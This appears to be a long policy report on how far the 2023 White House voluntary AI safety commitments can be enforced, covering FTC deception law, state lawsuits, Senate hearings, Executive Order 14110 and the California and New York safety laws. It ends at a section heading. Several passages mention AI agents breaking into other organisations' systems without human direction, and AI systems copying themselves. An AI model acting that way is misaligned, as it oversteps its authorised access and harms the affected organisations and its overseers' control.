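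A company isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. The policy statement gives the example that a few people might believe Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. However, it once rejected a seller's defence that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was only puffery.

The agency presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and those that significantly involve health or safety. For other claims, it may need evidence of materiality, such as a reliable survey or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

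Kelley Drye relied heavily on the promises' net impression, arguing that the FTC would consider how an ordinary consumer, rather than a contracts lawyer, understood them. The broader wording of the fact sheet seems to support this argument, but the White House wrote the fact sheet, so a company could answer that it isn't responsible for someone else's summary, particularly if, like OpenAI, it published the detailed text, including the scope clause. The FTC would have a better argument against a company that described the promises just as broadly in its own blog post.

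### Why a promise matters legally

Without a promise, the FTC would find it harder to use deception law against a company that released an untested model. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes a case against International Harvester, whose products could spray hot fuel on people. FTC staff argued that selling a product implied a basic level of safety, so the company's silence about the danger was deceptive. The Commission rejected this argument because treating pure silence as deception would have expanded the concept "virtually without limits". It instead found the company's conduct unfair because of the injuries.

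A company that signed the commitments has publicly said that it will test its models, and the FTC can compare that statement with what the company does. An AI company that has never mentioned safety testing has some protection from a deception case if it does none. The commitments therefore have some legal value even though they include no penalties.

FTC enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that makes detailed safety promises takes on a legal risk that a competitor that makes none avoids, and its lawyers may advise it to use vaguer words next time.

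Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the results of relying on companies' own privacy promises. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. Less than eighteen months later it dropped the request and concentrated on making online services disclose and follow their privacy policies. In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, Levine (2023) called such choices "grave mistakes". Companies went on collecting intimate information about people's lives, often while following policies that few customers read.

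Levine gave this speech a week after the second group of companies signed. He didn't mention the commitments, but he said self-regulation works when it has clear aims, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, a legal framework and an outside enforcer such as the FTC. He thought AI lacked some of these, including agreement on how companies should report their systems' weaknesses. Section 5 could let the FTC act as the outside enforcer, but it could not create an independent body or make the promises more demanding.

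### The Safe Harbor and advertising cases

Kelley Drye's main precedents concerned the US-EU Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies joined voluntarily by declaring that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and in 2014 it approved final orders against 14 of them.

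The firm also cited two cases involving codes written by the advertising industry. Google agreed in 2012 to pay $22.5 million over privacy assurances it had given users of Apple's Safari browser. In 2023 the FTC acted against GoodRx, which helps people find cheaper medicines, for sharing sensitive health information with advertisers.

These cases show that the FTC can enforce a code that nobody has to join. They differ from a case over the White House commitments in several ways:

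| Point | Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies made the claim | Usually in their own privacy policies | At the White House, and on some companies' websites |
| What they claimed | That they took part in the scheme or followed its rules | That they would do certain things in future |
| How the FTC could check | Often by looking at an official list of participants | Easily for a public report, but only with internal records for most other promises |
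| Who the promise protected | People whose data the company held | The public in general |
| The FTC's role | Part of the scheme | Not mentioned |

The difference in what companies claimed probably matters most. Many Safe Harbor companies claimed to hold a current certification after it had lapsed, so the FTC only had to compare the website with the list. A signatory to the commitments stated what it intended to do. If it later changes course, it can argue that the statement was true when made. The FTC could reply that a company that leaves the promise on its website is telling each new visitor that it is keeping that promise.

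GoodRx is a closer match in that the FTC accused it of breaking a promise to keep information confidential. But its customers had given it details about their health, so they had an obvious personal interest in whether it kept that promise. Fewer people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to publish a safety report.

Kelley Drye also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Companies may settle to avoid an expensive trial, so a settlement doesn't establish whether a judge would have agreed with the agency.

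### A covered model without a report

Suppose a July signatory releases a chatbot that is clearly more powerful than any rival's, so the scope clause covers it on any reading. The company sells subscriptions for $20 a month, and its website still displays the detailed text of the commitments. Four months after the release, it has published no report on the model's safety tests or limitations.

The FTC could easily identify the claim, because the company promised a report for every significant new public release in scope. It also would not need documents from the company to show that there was no report.

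The company would point out that the promise has no deadline and insist that a report was on its way. That answer would be good a week after release but weaker after four months, because the report is supposed to tell people about limitations that affect how they should use the model. A reasonable customer would expect to have that information while using it. Even if the company's reading is also reasonable, the company would still be liable under the policy statement if another reasonable reading was false.

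It would be harder to show that the promise was material. The FTC would start with a presumption that it was, because the promise was an express claim about safety. But the policy statement partly justifies the presumption for express claims by assuming that businesses advertise what they think customers care about. This company could say that it made the promise to satisfy the president, never used it to sell subscriptions, and had no evidence that any customer had read it.

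The FTC might do better to focus on business customers. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors might well want to see the safety tests. If the model's developer had given the hospital a sales brochure saying that it followed the White House commitments, the agency could show much more easily that the promise was material.

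On these facts the FTC would have a reasonable but uncertain case. The case would be much stronger if the company had said on its product page that it publishes a safety report with every major model. The FTC would then barely need the White House document, because the company would have made a false statement about its own product to the people buying it.

### Research the company did not prioritise

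Suppose a company halves the team that studies bias and other societal risks while spending far more on making its models powerful. Former employees accuse it of breaking its promise to "prioritize" such research.

To enforce the promise to prioritize research on societal risks, the FTC would have to show what a reasonable consumer thought it meant. Some might expect the company to spend more on this research than before, while others might expect it to put the research ahead of other research or simply continue it. The company could say that it had kept its best people and given them the most important projects. The text's net impression wouldn't help much, because the FTC could use it to show that readers took away a general message, but not to establish how large a research team the company had promised.

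The company might also argue that the promise was so obviously general that customers would not take it seriously. The FTC could answer that the promise concerned safety, which people do take seriously. But it would still struggle to show that halving the team made the promise false, or that the team's size would affect anyone's decision to use the chatbot.

The FTC would probably fail if it accused the company only of doing too little research on societal risks. It would have a better case if the company had made a more specific claim. If the company had told customers that it spent a fifth of its research budget on societal risks when the true figure was 2%, the FTC could check the accounts. The FTC would also have a better case if the company had closed the team that studied those risks, done no such research for a year, and left the promise on its website.

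### Evidence, money and free speech

Most of the promises fall between these two examples. The promise on model weights has some definite parts, but outsiders can't check them. The FTC can, by ordering a company to hand over documents. It was already investigating OpenAI before the July announcement, according to press reports that Kelley Drye cited.

The FTC needs some reason to investigate before it uses this power. A former employee might provide one, as might a theft from the company that became public. Nonnecke's point about documents also applies best to companies that do the tests. A company that skipped them would produce fewer records, although if the FTC asked for test results, their absence would itself be useful evidence.

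A successful case might not cost the company much. The FTC used to rely on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for customers, but in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) the Supreme Court held that the section does not allow this. Levine called the ruling a "major blow". The agency can still seek an order to stop the deception, and can sometimes obtain money by other, slower routes. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it can seek a fine if the company later violates the order. It obtained the $22.5 million from Google this way, because Google was already under a privacy order.

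Even the FTC's old power to recover money for consumers would have been awkward to use here, because it's hard to say how much a subscriber lost when a company didn't publish a report. The more useful remedy would be an order requiring the company to stop misrepresenting its safety practices, and perhaps to let an outside assessor check them for years. FTC privacy settlements have often included such assessments. For a company with a poor record, an assessor would fill one of the largest gaps in the commitments.

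The FTC could obtain fines for first violations by writing a binding rule about AI safety claims. Levine described similar rules on other subjects, such as impersonation scams. But in January 2026 his successor, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

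The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a company could also argue that the commitments were political speech. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) applied its rules only to commercial speech. A company that stood beside the president and discussed how the country should manage AI was taking part in a political debate, but it was selling something if it later told business customers that it followed the commitments. The FTC would again have a stronger case if it sued over the sales material.

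### The change of direction at the FTC

Kelley Drye made its prediction when the FTC was publicly insisting that existing law covered AI. In September 2024 the agency announced five AI cases together as Operation AI Comply, but it brought no cases over the commitments before the administration changed in January 2025. The scope clause covered few models at first, and the breaches most visible to outsiders came later. The FTC had a new chairman by the time Google published its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

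FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had been a commissioner since the Biden administration and had opposed some of the agency's AI cases from that period. He argued that the FTC had no authority to regulate AI and repeated this at a congressional hearing in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review investigations begun under Biden and reconsider any existing orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Levine, who had left the agency, predicted "a free-for-all for the most connected companies".

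The FTC later canceled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that the earlier commissioners had accused of giving customers a tool for writing fake reviews. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC decided the complaint described no violation of Section 5, because it didn't allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or knew that its users would.

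This change doesn't rule out a case over a broken promise. Such a case would concern a company's own statements rather than what other people might do with its product, which was the issue in Rytr. The FTC has continued to pursue false statements about AI. It took action against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text, and against Air AI for misleading small businesses about how much they could earn. DiResta describes this as a "dual approach", with fewer restrictions on AI itself and continued enforcement against deception.

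The cases DiResta describes mostly involve sellers who took people's money by making false claims about what a product could do, and none involves a frontier developer or a promise to test models. Cases against such sellers are easier because the sellers made the claims to sell the product and customers could show what they had lost.

Ferguson's position on Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is a worse sign for the prospects of a case about safety. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. Ferguson voted against the referral and wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint isn't public, so it may have had flaws unrelated to safety claims. But Moriarty notes that several states made the straightforward allegation that Snap called the same chatbot safe for children when it wasn't.

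### The proposed statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on a different kind of promise from the 2023 commitments. The agency wrote in its announcement that a company might violate Section 5 if it distorted an AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. President Trump had ordered the agency to issue a statement on state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output. The two sitting commissioners voted for the proposal, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

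The proposal relies on what companies tell customers and on what they imply by selling AI as a tool for solving problems. The FTC reasons that customers therefore expect accurate answers, as far as the technology allows. An ordinary mistake by a chatbot would not violate the law. But a company could be deceiving people if it deliberately trained the model to favour some aim other than accuracy and didn't tell them clearly, and a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be clear enough.

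Moriarty, a former adviser to the FTC's previous chair, calls this a "fairly aggressive" theory and thinks it would apply just as well to other things people expect of AI companies, such as reasonable data security. If the FTC can enforce a claim a company never put in words, it should be able to enforce a written promise to test a model or publish a report. But the theory depends on an implied claim much like the one the Commission rejected in the International Harvester case, so a court may not accept it. It also doesn't remove the doubts about whether the commitments mattered to customers.

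The proposal could create a problem for a company that takes some of the 2023 promises seriously. Red-teaming for bias is useful mainly if the company then reduces the bias it finds. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that companies may have difficulty reconciling the policy with their own responsible-AI commitments. If a company trains a model to stop associating certain jobs with men, it might regard the change as correcting an error, while the FTC might regard it as an ideological distortion. The company could reduce the risk by explaining the change prominently. It could start with a safety report of the kind the commitments require, although the FTC might not consider a technical report prominent enough.

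### State consumer law

States have their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which Kelley Drye noted give them authority "virtually identical" to the FTC's. A state attorney general can sue without the FTC's permission, and many of these laws allow fines for a first violation. States can therefore avoid two of the main obstacles to federal enforcement, the limited penalties and the agency's politics. They would still have to show that a promise was definite enough and mattered to customers.

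Utah, Texas and Arkansas used this approach against Snap. Their complaints compared the company's assurances that My AI was "designed with safety in mind" to examples of its responses, including advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. These cases are closer to a case over the commitments than anything the FTC has done, since they concern what a company said about an AI model's safety. But Snap's statements were about a product that children were using, and deception about such a product is easier to prove and explain than a breach of a general promise about future models.

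On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the technology newsletter Platformer. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so the federal government's reluctance to burden AI companies has not stopped officials in the president's own party from suing. Florida had already sued in June.

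The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win people's trust and then abusing that trust by encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, a claim close to the subject of the 2023 promises. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

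As Platformer and Fortune describe them, these suits rest on how OpenAI designed and presented ChatGPT, not on its commitments to the White House. The states could still use the commitments as evidence, since OpenAI's promise of outside testing might help show what it had led the public to expect. OpenAI could respond that the promise covered only models in scope, that it did bring in outside testers, and that the five areas of risk did not include a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager.

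Such lawsuits can produce large sums and changes in behaviour. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's use of social media, and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. But the states had alleged harm to large numbers of children. A state that sued over a missing safety report would have much less harm to point to and could expect to win less.

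### The nonprofits' suit

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but some state laws let private groups sue. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. All but SpaceX had signed the 2023 commitments. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

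In their deception case, the states say that OpenAI wrongly told people its product was safe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' statements in nearly the opposite way. The nonprofits quote executives who said that AI might be catastrophic, and argue that the executives were right. One executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The nonprofits also cite incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without human direction.

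The nonprofits challenge the development of frontier AI itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The 2023 commitments do not forbid either practice, and the eighth promise supports building frontier systems, so a company could have kept every promise and still lose this case.

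The nonprofits say that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. The companies might cite the commitments in their defence, as evidence that they test their models and manage the risks, but that would invite the other side to ask for their test results and security records.

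## Whether the promises would lead to law or take its place

Many people who judged the commitments in July 2023 wanted Congress to pass binding rules, but they disagreed about whether the promises made such rules more likely. The White House called the promises a bridge to law. Others feared that Congress would use them as an excuse to do nothing, as they thought it had with earlier promises from social media companies.

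### The July hearing

Four days after the announcement, a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology held a hearing on how to regulate AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, praised the companies for making "eight profoundly significant commitments" and thanked President Biden for acting. He then called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He complained that on some of the most serious dangers, the companies had agreed only to give the problem their attention.

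Blumenthal also used the promises as an argument for legislation. He wanted licences for companies doing high-risk work, testing by independent bodies, limits on some uses of AI, and rules on transparency. He said the companies' promises on testing and transparency showed that such goals were "achievable" and would not stifle innovation.

This argument conflicts somewhat with his criticism. If the promises were too vague to require much, companies' willingness to make them is weak evidence that they could meet a strict law. The promises were also only four days old, so nobody could yet know how they affected innovation. Still, the promises made it harder for the seven companies to argue that outside testing or watermarking was unreasonable in principle.

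Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal gave an example of the problem with nonspecific promises. He said Anthropic had spent months working with leading biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone misuse biology, while another company, which he didn't name, had basically used graduate students for the same task. Both companies could call this red-teaming, and he asked whether a law should set qualifications for the testers.

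Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the only witness from a signatory, agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise. But he thought it mattered more that regulators could update the tests, because developers sometimes discover that a test they trusted does not work.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, wrote that the White House commitments bound some companies to test their models, but that legislation "could go further" by requiring the tests for all models and requiring a model to pass before release. The eight promises do neither. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this might be necessary. He also wanted more money for research into testing, since without good measurements a regulator would be a "rubber stamp".

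Amodei asked for more law in his testimony, which counts against the view that all the companies signed to avoid regulation, even if his position also served Anthropic's interests. A company that has already promised to do expensive tests may want the law to impose the same costs on its rivals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the promises for listing several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems but committing companies only to "give significant attention" to them (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He wanted regulators to remove a system from the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people. A company might go out of business while trying to prove that the behaviour would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to understand its system before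 selling it.

The July promise commits a company to look for self-replication, but under Russell's rule the company would lose any product that replicated itself. He dismissed the objection that developers couldn't reliably prevent such behaviour as "no excuse".

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, asked for national and international regulation "beyond voluntary guidelines", with independent audits and criminal penalties for deploying systems with dangerous capabilities (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He didn't mention the commitments in that statement, but he brought them up when senators questioned him. He said the companies that had made them probably had different ideas of what counted as a dangerous system, so the government should write a definition and keep revising it.

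Blumenthal told the three witnesses that their testimony pointed out how unspecific and unenforceable the promises were. This described Russell's statement fairly but overstated what Amodei and Bengio had written.

### Republicans at the hearing

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, argued for a bill that he and Blumenthal had introduced to let people sue AI companies. Rights that people can't enforce in court "don't mean anything", he said. He didn't discuss the White House commitments, but his point would apply to them too, since they give nobody a right to sue.

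Hawley doubted that Congress would act. He said that in his time in the Senate he had heard plenty of talk about large technology companies, but he had seen "absolutely zero movement" to put meaningful legislation to a vote.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. When she asked whether Congress would therefore have to "mandate a structure", he said yes, but warned that passing a law would not be enough. He estimated that companies committed hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year by calling people on the national Do Not Call list, because the government hardly enforced it.

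Both Republicans wanted rules, but for different reasons. Hawley feared that a few companies would control the technology, and Blackburn spoke about children's safety, privacy and Nashville musicians whose work AI could imitate. Neither argued that the promises made legislation unnecessary. But senators who choose to attend hearings on AI regulation may favor it more than their colleagues do, so these two are weak evidence of what Republicans in general thought.

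### The fear that pledges kill bills

Axios collected several Democrats' reactions that week. Edward Markey of Massachusetts said it was "essential" that Congress pass further measures. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was glad the administration had secured the promises but said that "congressional action is needed". Mark Warner, who was asking for wider promises, agreed that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress. Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, particularly liked the promise on watermarking but wanted more. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, planned to pass a comprehensive AI framework in the "coming months".

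Axios attributed lawmakers' wariness of voluntary promises to their experience with social media companies over the previous eight years. In its account, when members of Congress proposed a law, the companies would quickly announce a new measure to show that they could handle the problem themselves, and the bill would die. Axios gave political advertising, privacy and content moderation as examples.

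A company's promise could help defeat a bill. The company first adopts the parts of the bill that burden it least. Legislators who were unsure about the bill can then say that the problem is being solved, and party leaders can more easily give the Senate's limited hours to something else. The bill expires when that Congress ends, and its supporters have to start again. Meanwhile, the company can change its policy whenever it likes. The promise only has to make the law seem less urgent, even if no one believes it is as good as a law.

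In 2017 Klobuchar introduced the Honest Ads Act with Warner and the Republican John McCain. It would have required large websites to keep public records of the political ads they sold, including who paid for them. Facebook, Google and Twitter voluntarily created their own public archives of political ads, and Congress never passed the bill.

But Facebook and Twitter also publicly supported the Honest Ads Act in 2018. Their own measures may have made the bill seem less necessary, but opposition within Congress could have stopped it anyway. Axios itself blamed the failure of social media bills on party disputes, uninterested leaders and heavy lobbying as well as company promises. Despite the failure in Congress, Maryland passed its own law on political ads, the one newspapers later challenged in court.

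Axios also noted that most AI companies, unlike social media companies, had accepted that some regulation was coming and were talking to lawmakers early to influence it. Such companies would have more reason to use their promises to shape a law than to prevent one, for example by getting Congress to adopt tests they already carried out.

### The hope that Congress would use them as a draft

Others thought the promises would instead give legislators a starting point. The July text already listed dangerous capabilities to test for, and seven companies had accepted that list, so Congress would not have to write its own. Blumenthal said the promises matched much of what members of Congress had been saying, and he included watermarking and testing in his own proposals.

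Such a draft could save time on the parts companies and lawmakers already agreed on. It would help much less with the questions the companies had left open, such as which models need testing, what happens when one fails and who decides. Congress would still have to settle those questions, which are the most likely to divide it.

A draft written with the companies can also limit what people ask for. If legislators begin with eight promises that don't mention training data, supporters of artists' rights first have to get the subject added. Blumenthal and Hawley, however, went beyond the promises and wanted licences, an independent regulator and the right to sue.

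### The hearing on the day of the second round

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 12 September, the day eight more companies made the commitments. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, announced in his testimony that Nvidia was endorsing them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). By then Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline of their proposed law, and Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

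Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the outline. He wanted the government to license advanced models and high-risk uses, and to combine the licences with safety controls like those he thought had started to emerge in the White House commitments. He compared this to the government certifying a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. He was treating the promises as a draft for a licensing law, which would include some of their content and make companies comply.

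Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the senators against "half measures", steps that are necessary but not sufficient and that can create the illusion of having done enough while leaving companies' financial incentives unchanged. His examples were transparency, reducing bias and committing to ethical principles, and he called such principles "a poor substitute for laws".

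Hartzog didn't mention the commitments, but they include versions of his first two examples. His warning is also broader than the fear that pledges will keep bills from passing. Congress could require every company to publish safety reports, and he might still consider the law a half measure if companies could publish an alarming report and sell the model anyway. He wanted lawmakers to ban some uses of AI outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

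Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a law should cover whichever models were most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability, a problem that also affects the commitments' scope clause. Smith called this one of the critical questions people were still trying to answer. He said a small model that did only four things well could be very dangerous if one of them was designing a virus. Dally preferred to regulate models by use, with stricter rules for a model that chose medical procedures than for one that controlled a building's temperature.

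John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that the Senate could write a comprehensive law soon because, he said, most senators knew little about the details of AI. He said they were "more likely to take baby steps". He and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz had a short bill that would give people the right to know when AI had produced something they were seeing or hearing, and who owned the AI. Kennedy didn't suggest that the companies' promises had made a larger bill unnecessary.

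The next day Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums, as Tech Policy Press reported. These were private discussions between senators and invited guests, including technology executives. Hawley thanked Smith for also being willing to answer questions in public.

### What Executive Order 14110 made binding

President Biden issued the first binding rules on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their red-teaming.

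Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, companies had to report any results in several areas, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence events, and self-replication. The July promise on red-teaming covers nearly the same subjects but also includes chemical and radiological weapons and societal risks such as bias.

The order was firmer than the promises because companies were legally required to answer. It also had a measurable threshold, so nobody had to decide whether a model was "overall" more powerful than GPT-4. Until officials chose a better threshold, the order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But the threshold was so high that the order probably covered no model then on the market.

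In other ways the order required less. Companies had to report to the government but not to the public. The order didn't ban companies from releasing a model that had done badly in a test. It told officials to study the available watermarking methods and prepare guidance for labelling the government's own content, but it didn't require companies to mark theirs.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule. On 23 January, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or change anything that conflicted with his new policy.

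The revocation of the binding version didn't affect the eight voluntary promises, which the companies had made separately. This is a small point in favour of promises, since a new president can't cancel them by order.

### What Congress did

Blumenthal had hoped for a law by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass one. Schumer and three other senators published a plan for AI policy in May 2024, but it only listed recommendations for committees to turn into bills. By early December 2026 Congress had still passed no general law requiring companies to test frontier models, protect their weights or report on their safety.

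In September 2026, the White House again turned to a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the "morally binding" commitment on audits and internal controls. People who feared that promises would take the place of law had predicted this. But the 2023 promises weren't necessarily the reason, because the president who made the new agreement had also revoked his predecessor's binding order.

Congress did pass a narrower law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Klobuchar sponsored with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The 2023 promises didn't cover this subject, although Warner had wanted companies to address it.

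In September 2024, several AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, made separate voluntary promises to the White House about sexual images. Congress passed the Take It Down Act the following spring. The promises mostly concerned how companies trained their models, while the law concerns people who publish images and the platforms that host them, so the law did not make the promises binding. Still, its passage shows that a voluntary promise doesn't always remove the pressure for a law on a related subject.

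### What California and New York did

State legislatures went further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It took effect in January 2026 and turned several of the 2023 promises into legal duties for companies that develop models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

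| Promise | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Report results to the federal government | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and say how far outsiders took part |
| Sharing information | Reports to the federal government | Reports of serious safety incidents to the state |
| Model weights | Report protective measures | Include the security of unreleased weights in the published plan |
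| Outside reports of flaws | No duty on companies | No bug bounty, but a state channel for reporting incidents |
| Marking content | No duty on companies | No duty |
| Public reports | No duty on companies | Publish a report by the time a new frontier model is released |
| Research on societal risks | No duty on companies | No duty |
| AI for society's challenges | No duty on companies | No duty |

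SB 53 fills some of the gaps that critics found in 2023. It sets a deadline for public reports, which would have settled the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. A large developer must not mislead people about whether it is following its own safety plan. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general who caught a company inventing test results could sue under this rule without showing that the company had deceived consumers, which is one of the harder parts of a Section 5 case.

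But SB 53 leaves companies to write their own safety plans. A company decides how to test its models and what level of risk is too high, and it can change the plan if it publishes the new version with an explanation. The law mainly requires the company to follow the plan it has published. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, so a false claim about bias in a hiring tool would fall outside the rule.

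Amodei asked in 2023 for tests that a model must pass before release. SB 53 doesn't require them, and it doesn't include Russell's rule that a company must withdraw a model that copies itself.

A separate California law, SB 942, covers watermarking. Newsom signed it in 2024, and its start date was delayed to August 2026. It requires providers of large generative AI systems to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems produce, and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks. Like the 2023 promise, the law does not cover text.

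New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the changes before signing.

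These laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a judge could block the law, and Congress could override it with a federal one.

### Why the order of events proves little

The promises came in July 2023, the executive order in October and the state laws later. Defenders could say that each step led to the next, but critics could say that Congress passed no general law over the same three years because companies had persuaded it to wait.

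Neither conclusion follows from the dates. The administration was already drafting the order when it announced the promises, so both may have come from the same discussions. That would explain why their lists of dangers are so similar, even if the promises did not cause the order. Concern about ChatGPT and its successors could also have led to each of these measures separately.

Congress might have passed nothing even if the companies had refused to sign. It has tried and failed for more than twenty years to pass a general privacy law, and AI legislation raises many of the same disputes about lawsuits, state powers and costs to business. Evidence that the promises delayed a law might include a senator dropping support for a bill because of them, or a party leader citing them as a reason not to hold a vote. Nobody did either at Blumenthal's two hearings. Members may have said such things in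 private, and the promises could have delayed a law even if no one mentioned them, because Congress takes longer to act on bills that seem less urgent.

The text of SB 53 is better evidence of the White House commitments' influence than its date. In the law's opening findings, California's legislature noted that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Voluntary practice therefore gave legislators a starting point, and its weaknesses gave them a reason to act. But by 2025 companies had made other promises, including those at the 2024 Seoul summit, which dealt with safety frameworks much more directly. The White House commitments may have contributed, but it's hard to say how much.

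### Whether the promises have expired

The connection between the promises and law could matter for a company today because, under the expiry clause, the promises last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. No signatory appears to have announced that this has happened.

Federal regulation has almost certainly not ended the promises. Executive Order 14110 required reports on only some of the subjects they cover, and it has since been revoked. Even if the order had been broad enough to end the promises, the clause on when they expire doesn't specify whether revoking it would bring them back.

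The state laws are a stronger argument that the promises have expired, because California now has rules on safety plans, public reports, model weights and watermarks. But California has no equivalent of the promises on bug bounties or societal risks, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to use outside testers. The European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test and protect them since August 2025, so a company might cite that too. The clause doesn't rule this out, but the White House probably had federal rules in mind, since it was asking Congress for them at the time.

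It is also unclear whether the promises expire together or one at a time. If they expire together, a company could argue that rules on most of the eight subjects had released it from all of them, including its promise of red-teaming by outside experts. A law weaker than the promise would then reduce what the company had to do. If each promise lasts until a rule replaces it, the company would still be committed to the outside testing.

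The most natural reading is that the promises are still in effect, at least where no law covers the same issues. But if the FTC accused a company of breaking one, the company could argue that the promise had already lapsed, and the agency would have to persuade a judge that it had not.

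## What the companies later did

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues released the fullest study of the companies' conduct. They found that by the end of 2024 the sixteen signatories had, on average, published evidence of keeping about half of what they promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The study counted only what companies had chosen to publish, so a company with a low score may have done more than it disclosed.

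### How the researchers scored the promises

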